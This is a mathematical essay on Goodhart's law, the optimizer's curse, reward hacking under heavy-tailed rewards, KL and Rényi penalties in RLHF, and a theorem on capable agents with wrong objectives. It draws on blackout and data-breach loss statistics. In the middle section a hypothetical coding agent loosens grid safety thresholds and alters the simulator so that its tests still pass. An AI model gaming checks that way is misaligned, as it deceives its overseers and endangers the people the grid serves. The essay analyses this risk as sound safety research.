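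Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example, illustrated here with numbers. Suppose the proxy and the goal are two bell-curve variables with a correlation of 0.8, and only points within a distance of 5 from the centre are possible. An option with a proxy score of 3 has a goal value of about 2.4 on average. At a proxy score of 4, the goal value can be at most 3. At 4.9 it can be at most about 1, and at 5 the only possible point has a goal value of zero. Mild selection on the proxy therefore improves the goal, but pushing the proxy to its maximum removes all of that improvement.

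Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate two ways in which this happens:

- In *model insufficiency*, a simplified rule fits the observed range and fails outside it. If the true benefit of an adjustment x is x − x²/100, a straight line is at most 5 percent off for values up to 5. An optimizer that trusts the line will push x as far as it can go, and at x = 150 the benefit is −75.
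- In a *change of regime*, the relationship itself is different beyond some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so that the link between measured speed and damage changes there.

The relay at Wehrendorf was set to disconnect the Landesbergen line at 2,100 amperes. A controller that had learned from years of operation below that current could have had an excellent record and no information about what would happen at the threshold.

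The two effects call for different responses. Garrabrant classes the optimizer's curse as "regressional" Goodhart, the mildest kind, in which the best policy is still to pick the option with the highest score but expect its true value to be lower than its score. In extremal Goodhart, the optimizer reaches states where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did in ordinary states, so an option with a moderately high score can be better than the one with the highest. More data from ordinary states will shrink the random errors behind the curse, but it won't reveal a step that lies outside those states.

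Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, combined the two ideas under the name "Goodhart's Curse". If people give a powerful optimizer a proxy U in place of their true values V, its search for high U is also an unintended search for places where U exceeds V. A wider search can find smaller flaws. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to remedies. A prior, an estimate of the system's own uncertainty or a rule for acting conservatively can also contain errors, and a wide search tends to pick options that look good because of those errors.

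Goodhart's Curse doesn't always apply, and it is stated without exact conditions for when it does. If the proxy and the goal follow ordinary correlated bell curves with no boundary, picking the highest proxy score remains the best way to get a high goal value, however many options there are. A large gap between U and V isn't necessarily dangerous either. In the example with the boundary, the strongest possible selection ends at a goal value of zero, the average for a random choice, so the optimization achieves nothing but does no damage.

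### How common hazards are among the top scores

For damage, the extra premise has to hold: hazards must be more common among high scores than overall. Call an action hazardous if it would cause large damage in the current state, let p be the share of hazardous actions, and let S be an action's score. Bayes' rule gives the share of hazards among actions that score above a threshold t:

P(hazard | S > t) = p × P(S > t | hazard) / [p × P(S > t | hazard) + (1 − p) × P(S > t | no hazard)].

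Among actions that score above t, the odds of a hazard are the original odds multiplied by one ratio. That ratio is the probability that a hazardous action scores above t divided by the probability that an ordinary action does.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is hazardous and the scores of ordinary actions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The table gives the share of actions scoring above several thresholds that are hazardous, under three assumptions: the hazard adds 2σ to the score, adds 1σ, or leaves the average score unchanged but doubles the spread.

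| Score above | Ordinary actions scoring this high | Hazard adds 2σ | Hazard adds 1σ | Hazard doubles the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 1 in 44 | 0.2% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 3σ | 1 in 740 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 4σ | 1 in 32,000 | 7% | 0.4% | 7% |
| 5σ | 1 in 3.5 million | 32% | 1.1% | 68% |
| 6σ | 1 in 1 billion | 76% | 2.8% | 99% |

With the 2σ bonus, an optimizer that picks among a few dozen options has less than a 1% chance of picking a hazardous one. An optimizer that can find options scoring above 6σ will usually pick a hazardous one, even though the score does not measure damage and only one action in 10,000 is hazardous.

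In the last column, hazardous actions score no better on average than the others, but their scores are more erratic, as they might be if the hazards lie in unfamiliar conditions where the simulation is poor. That alone is enough for the curse to fill the top of the ranking with them.

If hazard and score are unrelated, the share of hazards stays at 0.01 percent above every threshold, and the optimizer is as safe as a random choice. If the hazard lowers the score by 2σ, the share above 4σ falls to about three in a billion, so a harder search makes the system safer. Rarity also still reduces the risk when the hazard raises the score. With a 2σ bonus and one hazard in a billion instead of one in 10,000, the share above 6σ is only 0.003 percent.

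These figures assume the bell curve holds far out in its tail, where there is usually no data. If scores thin out exponentially instead, a bonus of two standard deviations multiplies the odds by 7.4 at any threshold high enough for the exponential to apply, and the share never rises above 0.07 percent. The tail of the proxy's error also matters. The heavier it is compared with the goal's tail, the worse the results of strong optimization (*Take Goodhart Seriously*, 2025).

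Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, finds the same two cases in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a score fitted to people's preferences. This training usually multiplies the probability of each possible output by exp(k × score) and rescales, where k is larger the harder the training optimizes. If hazardous outputs score 2 points more than the rest, their odds grow by a factor of exp(2k), which is 7.4 for k = 1 and about 22,000 for k = 5. At k = 5, hazardous outputs that began as one in 10,000 become 69 percent of all outputs. But Gans also proves that when the score equals true quality, the same weighting makes good outputs more likely at every k and benefits anyone who prefers higher quality. When the score differs from true quality, the weighting can amplify the difference.

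Some systems are likely to have the dangerous kind of link because keeping a safety margin usually worsens something that a proxy measures. Spare capacity on a line counts as unused capacity, and a protective shutdown counts as an outage, so an action that reduces the margin raises the score before it causes any harm. Other proxies have the opposite effect, such as one that heavily penalizes loading lines close to their true limits. Any check of which case applies has to include high-scoring actions, because the average over all actions can look harmless in both cases.

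### A theorem about capable agents with the wrong objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) tries to derive the danger instead of assuming it. It proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that knows nothing is safe, while a highly capable agent with a slightly informative proxy causes catastrophe.

In their model a designer has a true reward r*, which assigns each possible outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent receives a proxy reward r̂, learns exactly how its environment works, and then follows the policy with the highest expected r̂. Both rewards depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them, which is what the authors mean by a consequentialist objective. They measure performance against two baselines:

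- The *contemporary value* V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy that somebody picks without any information about the environment or about r*. An untrained neural network in control of a robot is an example. The robot falls over and lies there.
- The *primordial value* V̄ is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment perfectly and maximizes a reward function with no information about r*. Here a superbly capable robot pursues an arbitrary goal.

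Suppose a control room has 1,000 buttons, of which 990 have no noticeable effect and ten each cause a different blackout. Someone who presses a button at random causes a blackout 1 percent of the time. But ten of the 11 possible outcomes are blackouts, so an agent that ranks the outcomes by an arbitrary score and presses a button that leads to the top one will cause a blackout ten times out of 11. Bad outcomes can therefore make up most of what a capable agent could bring about, even when random actions rarely cause them.

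The model therefore does not need the premise from Bayes' rule. The score is arbitrary and unrelated to damage. The agent is dangerous because it selects among outcomes, and 990 of the buttons lead to the same harmless outcome, which counts only once.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward under an arbitrary goal. A catastrophe in this sense is clearly worse than leaving the system alone, but an adversary that minimized r* could do much more damage.

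Their main theorem is a lower bound on how much the proxy must convey about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p_att) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The mutual information between the two rewards, I(r*; r̂), sets a minimum on the number of bits the designer has to supply. The first factor in the bound, D(a ‖ b) = a log2(a/b) + (1 − a) log2((1 − a)/(1 − b)), measures how far the required performance is from that of an arbitrary goal, and grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second factor, the attainability p_att, is the probability that an agent pursuing a given outcome can bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the outcome with the highest average. If most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, the proxy has to rank many fallback outcomes correctly, which multiplies the number of bits required.

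In a simple case of the proof, each outcome has a 1 percent chance of being safe and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, all independently. A policy chosen uniformly at random leads to a safe outcome 95 percent of the time. The designer wants the agent to be safe at least 90 percent of the time.

1. Give every outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000. Then draw one label at random and declare only the outcomes with that label attainable. This is equivalent to making each outcome attainable one time in 1,000.
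2. The designer fixes the proxy before anyone draws the label. For each label there is one outcome that the proxy ranks highest, and the agent will bring about the one that belongs to the label drawn.
3. A proxy without information about r* has a safe outcome at the top of each label 1 percent of the time. Raising that to 90 percent takes at least D(0.9 ‖ 0.01), or about 5.5 bits.
4. Because rewards are independent, what the proxy conveys about one label doesn't help with any other. The costs add up to about 5,500 bits for the 1,000 labels. The designer can't save bits by treating some labels better than others, because D is convex.

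With less than that, the agent falls short of 90 percent, while a random policy would have achieved 95.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an imagined coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If the agent acts at random, it will hardly get a change past the reviewers. If it instead capably maximizes a reward based on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests, it can do damage. Most outages come from protective shutdowns when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could rule out this trick once they had thought of it, but the theorem concerns how many such tricks there might be.

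### A limited amount of optimization

The same authors prove that a poor proxy can still be useful if the agent doesn't optimize it too hard. They start from P₀, an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and let the agent choose a distribution P over policies that maximizes

k × (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀),

where D now measures how far P departs from P₀, and k is the optimization pressure. The solution multiplies the probability of each policy by exp(k × expected proxy reward), the same weighting as in Gans's analysis. At k = 0 the agent behaves like P₀ and achieves V₀, and as k grows it approaches the unrestrained agent of the main theorem.

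Under Goldilocks' Law, however few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy within that budget and some k above zero for which the agent does better than V₀, provided that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The proxy used in the proof is a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. Raising k slightly from 0 increases the expected true reward at a rate proportional to the variance in true value among the policies. The noise has no systematic effect at that point because it is as likely to favour bad policies as good ones.

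Despite its name, the law guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists. A given proxy may be unsuitable, and one that conflicts with the true reward does harm from the first increase in k. The law also doesn't show how to find the right k, and the gain may be tiny.

*Quantilization*, which Garrabrant lists as a remedy for extremal Goodhart, offers a firmer guarantee. The agent picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1 percent of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one. Because it discards the other 99 percent, the share of hazards can grow at most a hundredfold, whatever the link between hazard and score. A hazard of one in 10,000 can reach 1 percent at worst, and in the example with the 2σ bonus it reaches 0.37 percent. The agent also gives up any good options further out in the tail. Even 0.37 percent is too high for a controller that chooses a new layout every 15 minutes,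 because it would pick a hazardous one about every three days.

### Which assumptions the theorem depends on

The bound is prohibitive only for some values of D and p_att. With V† at 0.5 and an arbitrary goal worth about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. The designer then needs at least 4 million bits if p_att is one in a million, and at least 4 billion if it is one in a billion. A person's choice between two alternatives conveys at most one bit, so a large company could collect 4 million bits, but 4 billion would be very hard to collect.

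Marklund and colleagues expect far higher numbers because describing a single outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes. But by their own analysis, D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to single one out, even if writing it down in full takes terabytes. Their estimate holds only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than that.

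The main theorem also treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learns that one blackout is bad has no reason to think the next one is. The paper acknowledges this limitation and proves a second version in which outcomes are grouped, with rewards identical within a group and independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but p_att is now the chance of attaining at least one outcome in the group. The paper argues that this changes little, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together.

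How dangerous a capable agent is in the model depends on how finely outcomes must be divided before everything in a group is equally acceptable. If a group contains a million outcomes and each is attainable one time in a million, independently of the others, the agent can attain at least one of them 63 percent of the time. The factor 1/p_att then drops from a million to 1.6. "The power stays on" describes a vast number of different histories, and a competent operator can nearly always bring about one of them. But some of those histories include a disabled alarm system or a rewritten simulator, so the group is too broad to have a single reward. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to future work.

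Another condition of the theorem is that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to how good it is. Engineers spend much of their effort making this false. They use fuses, relays and access controls to put bad outcomes out of reach, and where these work, even an arbitrary goal leads to acceptable results more often. A sufficiently capable agent may find ways around them, as the coding agent did with its thresholds, so the condition becomes more plausible as capability rises.

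The model also assumes that random behaviour is safe. Its catastrophe threshold is at or below V₀, so by definition the best uninformed policy can't be catastrophic. In the simple case, the 95 percent is set by hand. The assumption is reasonable for the coding agent, because reviewers check its work before it can affect the grid, but it would poorly describe random switching in a substation on an evening like 4 November 2006.

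The theorem also depends on how the agent in the model breaks ties. When several policies have the same expected proxy reward, the agent chooses among them by going down a fixed list of *outcomes*. A proxy that gives every outcome the same value contains no information about r*, yet an agent with this proxy still brings about the first attainable outcome on the list, which is as bad as pursuing an arbitrary goal. If the rule used a list of policies instead, the same agent would achieve V₀ with zero bits and the theorem would fail. The theorem therefore covers agents that always steer toward some definite outcome, but not agents that leave alone anything that doesn't affect their score.

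The theorem assumes that the agent has full knowledge of its environment and makes no prediction errors, so the optimizer's curse plays no part and all the harm comes from the wrong objective. A real agent has a wrong objective and also makes prediction errors. Its ignorance makes it less able to reach strange outcomes, which protects the designer in the same way as a low k, but its search will also favour options whose value it overestimates. Because the theorem covers only the limit of complete knowledge, it doesn't show how the danger changes as an agent's knowledge approaches that limit. The paper also lists as an open question the case of most systems that companies deploy today, which stop training at some point and then run with fixed parameters, without explicitly maximizing anything.

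### A shorter horizon in the same model

In the coding-agent example, an outcome is a whole trajectory of future observations, but the mathematics doesn't require the trajectory to be long. The control room with 1,000 buttons involves only one action, and the gap between random and capable behaviour is already large. The theorem can therefore still apply to an agent with a short horizon.

The bound is smaller for a single step because an agent can bring about fewer different outcomes, and each is easier to predict and to attain. If the outcomes in the simple case were attainable half the time instead of one time in 1,000, the minimum would fall from 5,500 bits to 11. Specifying a safe objective for the next 15 minutes may therefore be practical even when specifying one for the next ten years is not.

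If a proxy for a long future scores only the next 15 minutes, later events don't affect the score, but the model's rule still has the agent steer them toward an arbitrary outcome with full skill. A real controller with no stake in those events would have no reason to do so. The model therefore overestimates the long-term danger from such a controller, though the risk within those 15 minutes remains.

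The myopic training in Farquhar and colleagues' *MONA* falls partly outside the theorem for another reason. An overseer can set the immediate reward by judging whether the action itself looks sensible. Marklund and colleagues' results don't apply to objectives that evaluate actions directly, which they call "deontological". But if the reward only records the action's immediate measured result, the objective is consequentialist with a horizon of one step. In the control room, an agent with that objective would still choose its button by the result.

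## Theory and loss records: what heavy-tailed damage changes

The theorem about capable agents defines a catastrophe as performance below a threshold, no matter how far below. Real losses vary enormously, so a search's advantage over chance also depends on the *tail* of the damage, meaning how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If every blackout did about the same damage, the threshold would be enough, and a search would differ from chance only in causing a blackout sooner.

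When an optimizer follows a flawed proxy score, the tail of the score's error also matters, meaning how often the score overrates an option by a large amount. This tail is easy to confuse with the tail of the damage because people call both "heavy", but either can be heavy without the other. A grid controller's estimates of line currents might have modest bell-curve errors even though one small misjudgment can black out half a continent. A film recommender might be wildly wrong about a few films, but the worst result would be an evening spent on a dull film.

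### The worst of a million states

Suppose a searcher compares n states drawn at random and picks the most damaging one. On average, n × P(damage > d) of them do more damage than d, so the worst typically lies near the level where that number equals one. Under an exponential distribution with mean 1, P(damage > d) = e^(−d), which gives d = ln n. Under a Pareto distribution with minimum 1, P(damage > d) = d^(−α), which gives d = n^(1/α). The review *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the Pareto result both by this shortcut and exactly.

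| Distribution of damage | Average | Worst of 1,000 | Worst of 1 million | Worst of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Pareto, α = 1.3 | 4.3 | 203 | 41,000 | 8.4 million |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 11 | 534 | 285,000 | 152 million |

These are typical values. The average worst loss is higher, about 3 million for a million draws at α = 1.1, because a few runs produce losses far above the typical level.

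With b bits of selection strength, n is 2^b. Each extra bit adds 0.69 to the worst loss under the exponential distribution but multiplies it by 2^(1/α) under the Pareto, which is 1.41 at α = 2 and 1.88 at α = 1.1. Heavy tails therefore also make information about the system more valuable. The searcher with a meter needed 40 tests to gain the 40 bits that single out one combination of 40 switches. The worst loss across those combinations would be about 28 if damage were exponential and about a million if it were Pareto with α = 2.

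### What rare accidents cost

Random errors don't select, so their expected damage is simply the average, but a heavy tail changes where that average comes from. Take the worst fraction q of random events. Under the Pareto they are the events above q^(−1/α). Events above a level d contribute α/(α−1) × d^(1−α) to the average, and the whole average is α/(α−1), so the share of expected damage from the worst fraction q is

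q^(1 − 1/α).

For the exponential distribution, the corresponding share is q × (1 + ln(1/q)). The worst one-in-a-million events therefore account for 0.0015 percent of expected damage under the exponential, 0.1 percent at α = 2 and about 28 percent at α = 1.1.

Heavy tails multiply what an adversary gains from searching, which is a reason to spend safety money on keeping attackers out and on finding the worst states before they do. But heavy tails also mean that accidents nobody has seen yet can account for much of the expected loss even when no one is searching. At α = 1.1, an engineer who ignores one-in-a-million faults leaves out more than a quarter of the expected loss from chance alone. Records give little warning, because 53 percent of the expected loss comes from events that typically occur only once in 1,000 accidents.

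Halving the number of random faults halves the expected accidental loss at any α but does nothing against an attacker who can choose the fault. Removing dangerous states helps in both cases, though less against a search. If engineers remove half of the damaging states at every level of damage, the damage from the worst state that a search of fixed size finds falls by a factor of 1.88 at α = 1.1 and only 1.41 at α = 2.

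### When the average is infinite

At α = 1 or below, the Pareto distribution has no finite mean. Any actual set of losses still has an average, but that average grows with the number of losses N, roughly as N^(1/α − 1). At α = 0.7, a hundred times as many losses give an average about seven times as high, so a past average is a poor guide to the next decade.

Real damage has a cap, because a blackout can't affect more customers than the grid serves. The cap makes the mean finite, but at a low α the mean then depends mostly on the cap. If losses beyond the cap are counted as equal to it, then at α = 0.7 a cap of one million gives a mean of about 208 and a cap of one billion gives about 1,670. At α = 2, the mean is 2 with either cap. Estimating expected losses at a low α therefore largely means estimating the size of the worst possible event, for which there is little or no data.

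A cap also limits what search can gain. With a cap of 10,000 and α = 1.1, a searcher typically reaches the cap after comparing about 25,000 states (14.6 bits) and gains nothing from comparing more. The cap hardly affects searches that compare fewer states.

### One chosen act or many random ones

The comparison so far has been per act, which overstates the searcher's advantage. If a million random errors actually happen, the total damage includes the worst of them and all the others. A searcher who compares a million random states and then acts once can't do more damage than those million errors together. The searcher still has an advantage because they can compare the states on paper or in a simulation, so only one act has to succeed.

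The number of random errors needed to cause as much damage as one chosen act depends on the tail of the loss distribution. If the chosen act causes the worst loss in a million draws and each error causes the average loss from the table, the number is 14 under the exponential, 500 at α = 2 and about 26,000 at α = 1.1. Even with a heavy tail, a system that suffers a million faults for every attack could therefore lose more to chance than to attackers. A better-informed searcher increases the share of losses due to attacks, because the effective n can be far larger than the number of errors the system will ever make.

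When α is below 1, the largest event accounts for a large part of the total loss. At α = 0.7, the sum of many losses averages only about 3.3 times the largest loss, however many there are. One act chosen to cause a loss as large as the worst of a million random ones can therefore do roughly a third as much damage as all of them combined.

### Errors in the proxy

An indifferent optimizer selects options by a proxy score, which equals an option's true value plus an error. An extremely high score may come from a high value or a high error.

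Suppose value and error are independent, both follow a bell curve with the same mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, and their sum, the score, is 10. A split of 5 and 5 is then e^25 times as likely as a split of 10 and 0, so selecting for the score also selects for value. If both instead have densities proportional to 1/(1 + x)³ (a tail index of 2), then 10 and 0 is 35 times as likely as 5 and 5. A high score then comes mostly from one large term, and when the error has the heavier tail, that term is nearly always the error.

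Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the value has no upper bound, and the error is independent of it with a tail that falls off faster than any exponential, the expected value of the selected option grows without limit as selection gets stronger. They also prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected value returns to what a random choice would have given. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although under independence the optimizer achieves nothing rather than causing damage. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier essay by two of the same authors, includes an exercise to show that with independent errors an optimized choice is never worse on average than a random one.

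In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) ask whether the proxy and the goal are still correlated among the top-scoring options. They call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation falls to about zero, which makes further optimization useless, and strong when it turns negative, which makes further optimization harmful.

If a proxy is the sum of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error with mean 0.1, the goal averages 0.90 among the top scorers and stays there however strict the selection. If the error is instead Pareto with a minimum of 0.01 and a tail index of 2.5, the proxy has a correlation of 0.999 with the goal over all options. The goal then averages 0.98 among the top 0.7 percent of scores, but only 0.88 among the top one in 5,000 and 0.64 among the top one in 230,000. As selection gets stricter still, the average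 approaches 0.5, which is what a random choice would give. Stricter selection therefore loses an earlier gain, which doesn't contradict the exercise about independent errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for when to stop selecting. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, it can be counterproductive to select more narrowly than the top 49 percent, and safely selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the Pareto example, following the rule would mean stopping at about the top 5 percent, slightly too early. The rule doesn't apply to every error. Bell-curve errors allow far stronger selection, and if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation approaches 1 at the top. For log-normal errors, whose logarithm follows a bell curve, El-Mhamdi and Hoang have only numerical results, in which the goal rose, fell and then rose again.

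### When errors depend on the goal

Independence is a strong assumption. For instance, ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate. Without independence, an optimizer can do far worse than a random choice, even if the proxy is right on average for options of every quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case. The goal is never positive, and at every value of the goal the error has mean zero and the same variance. Only the error's tail differs, with an index that falls from 4 for the best options toward 3 for the worst. Strong selection then pushes the expected goal toward minus infinity, because the most extreme errors belong to the worst options. Checking the proxy's bias and variance would not reveal the problem.

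Light tails don't remove the problem. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies programs that generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let correct answers have bell-curve scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. The turning point lies roughly at

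n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and σ_c = 1, n* is about 7 when σ_w is 1.5 and about 3,000 when σ_w is 1.25. When σ_w is 1.1, n* exceeds 10^21, which is too large to reach in practice. The same effect appeared in the earlier table of hazards whose scores had double the spread.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze the case where goal and error follow a joint normal distribution with variances a and b and covariance c. At a high threshold m for the proxy, the goal averages about m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If the goal varies more than the error, this average grows without limit as m rises, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers falls to zero. They call this case benign. If the error varies more than the goal, the expression can be negative, as it is with a = 1, b = 4 and c =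 −1.8, and stronger selection then makes the goal steadily worse. Such a proxy is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, so an ordinary test would expose it.

They also give a heavy-tailed example in which large errors go with low values of the goal. The goal averages 1 over all options and cannot fall below 0, and selection drives its average to 0. This damage comes from the link between error and goal. At a given threshold, the average is lower when the error has a lighter tail, which seems to reverse the usual lesson, but fewer options also pass the threshold. The difference disappears at equal selection strength. Among the top one in a million options, the goal averages about a millionth whether the error's tail index is 2 or 3.

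These results narrow the vulnerable-states argument against indifferent optimizers. Heavy-tailed error is enough to waste strong optimization, but it causes damage only if the error also depends on value, so that the score overrates bad options in particular. Extremal Goodhart is one way this can happen. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers of general-purpose AI should accept a fixed limit on optimization because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The formula for n* partly supports this, since a small error in the estimated spreads can move the turning point by many orders of magnitude. Where people can check answers, though, they can also watch accuracy as n rises and stop when it falls.

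### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Developers who train language models on a learned reward usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The standard penalty is the KL divergence, the average of log2(P/Q) over the new model's outputs, where P is an output's probability under the new model and Q is its probability under the original. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the original can't exploit the reward's errors much.

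Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some model exceeds the target and stays within the limit. They construct this model by moving a little probability onto the outputs with rewards above a level t. One example of a heavy-tailed reward distribution is a Pareto distribution with α = 3, which has a mean of 1.5.

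- Raise the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent. The mean reward rises to 16.5, and the KL divergence is 0.22 bits.
- Raise the probability of rewards above one million from 10^−18 to one in 100,000. The mean reward is again 16.5, and the KL divergence is only 0.0004 bits.

In both cases the reward rises by about 17 standard deviations. If rewards followed a bell curve, the same divergences would allow a rise of at most 0.55 standard deviations in the first case and 0.024 in the second. The altered model behaves almost exactly like the original, so if the extreme rewards are errors, its true value hardly changes.

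The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence grow together during training, which could leave room for real improvement. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. The scores of 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model looked close to a bell curve, while one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched directly for high-scoring text. If 1 percent of responses used the best text they found, divergence would increase by about 19 bits and the average reward by only about 0.02.

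That leaves unexplained a 2023 finding by Leo Gao and colleagues that optimizing too hard against small reward models lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is dependence between error and value. One of their examples shows that light-tailed, unbiased errors aren't enough to keep value growing as selection gets stronger. In it, value follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the score has an error, with standard deviation 2, only when the value is between −1 and 1. They state that strong selection drives the expected value to 0. The limit works out to 1, but either way value stops growing, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors were independent of it.

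One better penalty is the Rényi divergence of order 2, log2 of the average of P/Q over the new model's outputs, which weighs large increases in probability much more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the two Pareto cases above it is 17 and 27 bits, rising as the KL divergence vanishes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence bounds the possible increase in reward for tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ) for some positive θ and K. Pareto tails are heavier than that, and the order they require depends on the tail index. Order 2 fails against the same construction once the index drops below 2, and an index of 1.1 requires an order above 11.

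Zhang and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model against a proxy reward and judged the results with a stronger reward model. Because ordinary reward models looked light-tailed, they made the tail heavy by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's ratings rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties they usually rose and levelled off. Raising scores to a power doesn't change which of two answers scores higher, so a program that keeps the best of n answers would have made the same choices. The collapse came from a training method that responds to the size of a score, which lets a few huge scores dominate.

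A developer can also make the reward's tail harmless by capping the reward, but this causes a problem when the damage has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to keep a moderate loss from becoming huge if its reward stopped falling at moderate losses. Likewise, a grid controller whose penalty stops rising at 100,000 disconnected customers would treat a blackout affecting 10 million as no worse than one affecting 100,000.

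### Measured tails

For blackouts, the best estimates put the tail index a little above 1. In *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) found an index of 1.31 ± 0.08 for the number of customers affected in the United States between 2002 and 2018, using the 448 blackouts that each affected more than about 140,000 customers. At that index, the worst 1 percent of these blackouts account for about a third of the expected loss.

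Earlier data leave the index much less certain. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) estimates it at 1.3 ± 0.3 for 1984 to 2002, based on about 59 large blackouts. At 1.6, the worst 1 percent of blackouts would account for 18 percent of the expected loss, and at 1.0 the mean loss would be infinite. The index also depends on how blackout size is measured. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* reports an index of about 1 for the power lost in North American blackouts, and concludes that large blackouts carry much more total risk than small ones.

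The tail index also varies with the cause of the outages. In *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) counted line outages per event at one utility in the northeastern United States. The index was 1.3 over 558 large events, but 1.03 where trees were the main cause, 0.50 for weather (based on only 29 events) and 2.5 for everything else. They put the largest possible event at roughly 5,000 outages, compared with 1,540 in the largest on record. Even with that cap, they would need more than 11 years of data to estimate the yearly total of outages in large events to within 10 percent. They recommend averaging the logarithms of event sizes instead, which needs about two years of data but measures the shape of the tail, not the expected loss.

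Personal data breaches have even heavier tails. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an index of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of identities lost per event. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, found that the index fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. They also estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million records and expected this maximum to grow by half within five years. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) reports that breaches of more than a billion records had already occurred by 2019, and puts the estimated maximum in the tens of billions. When the index is this low, the expected loss depends mainly on the maximum, so an error that large in the maximum makes the estimate of expected loss unreliable.

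A Pareto distribution fits only above some minimum size, and all these figures depend on where the analyst sets it. Nesti and colleagues note that fits to all blackouts, including small ones, give an index between 0 and 1 and so an infinite mean, while fits to the tail give a finite mean. The tails may not be Pareto at all. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* could not firmly exclude even an exponential for its blackout data, and warns that Pareto and log-normal tails are extremely hard to tell apart in samples of realistic size. The two can agree over the whole range of the data and still give very different odds for a disaster ten times larger than any on record.

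The records also describe events that happened, not the states a system could be in. Most of the recorded blackouts began with weather or equipment faults, so their index gives some information about random errors. An attacker's best option depends on the damage across all reachable states, including many that no storm has produced. Hackers, however, choose their targets, so the index for hacking already reflects some selection. Using it in the formula for the worst of n states would count that selection twice.

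### How protection against expected faults can produce heavy tails

In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle proposed that good design can cause heavy-tailed losses, through a mechanism they called *highly optimized tolerance*. A designer with a limited budget protects a system mostly against common faults, which leaves it vulnerable to great damage from rare ones.

Suppose there are 20 kinds of fault, and kind k makes up a share 2^(−k) of all faults, so the most common kind accounts for half of them and the rarest for about one in a million. The designer has 20 units of protection, and a fault causes a loss of 1/r if r units guard against it. If each kind gets one unit, every fault causes a loss of 1. The designer can minimize the expected loss by making r proportional to the square root of each fault's probability. This lowers the expected loss from 1 to 0.29, but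 raises the loss from the rarest fault to 123. Losses twice as large are now about a quarter as likely, which is a heavy tail with an index of 2, and it comes entirely from how the designer spread the protection.

The optimized system does better against the faults it was built for and much worse against any others. If the rarest fault makes up 1 percent of the total, the expected loss rises to 1.5, which is worse than with equal protection. An adversary who can pick the fault does 123 times as much damage as under equal protection. Equal protection becomes the better choice once an adversary picks more than about 0.6 percent of the faults. The designer in this example cares about damage, but minimizing *average* damage from random errors created the states that a search would look for.

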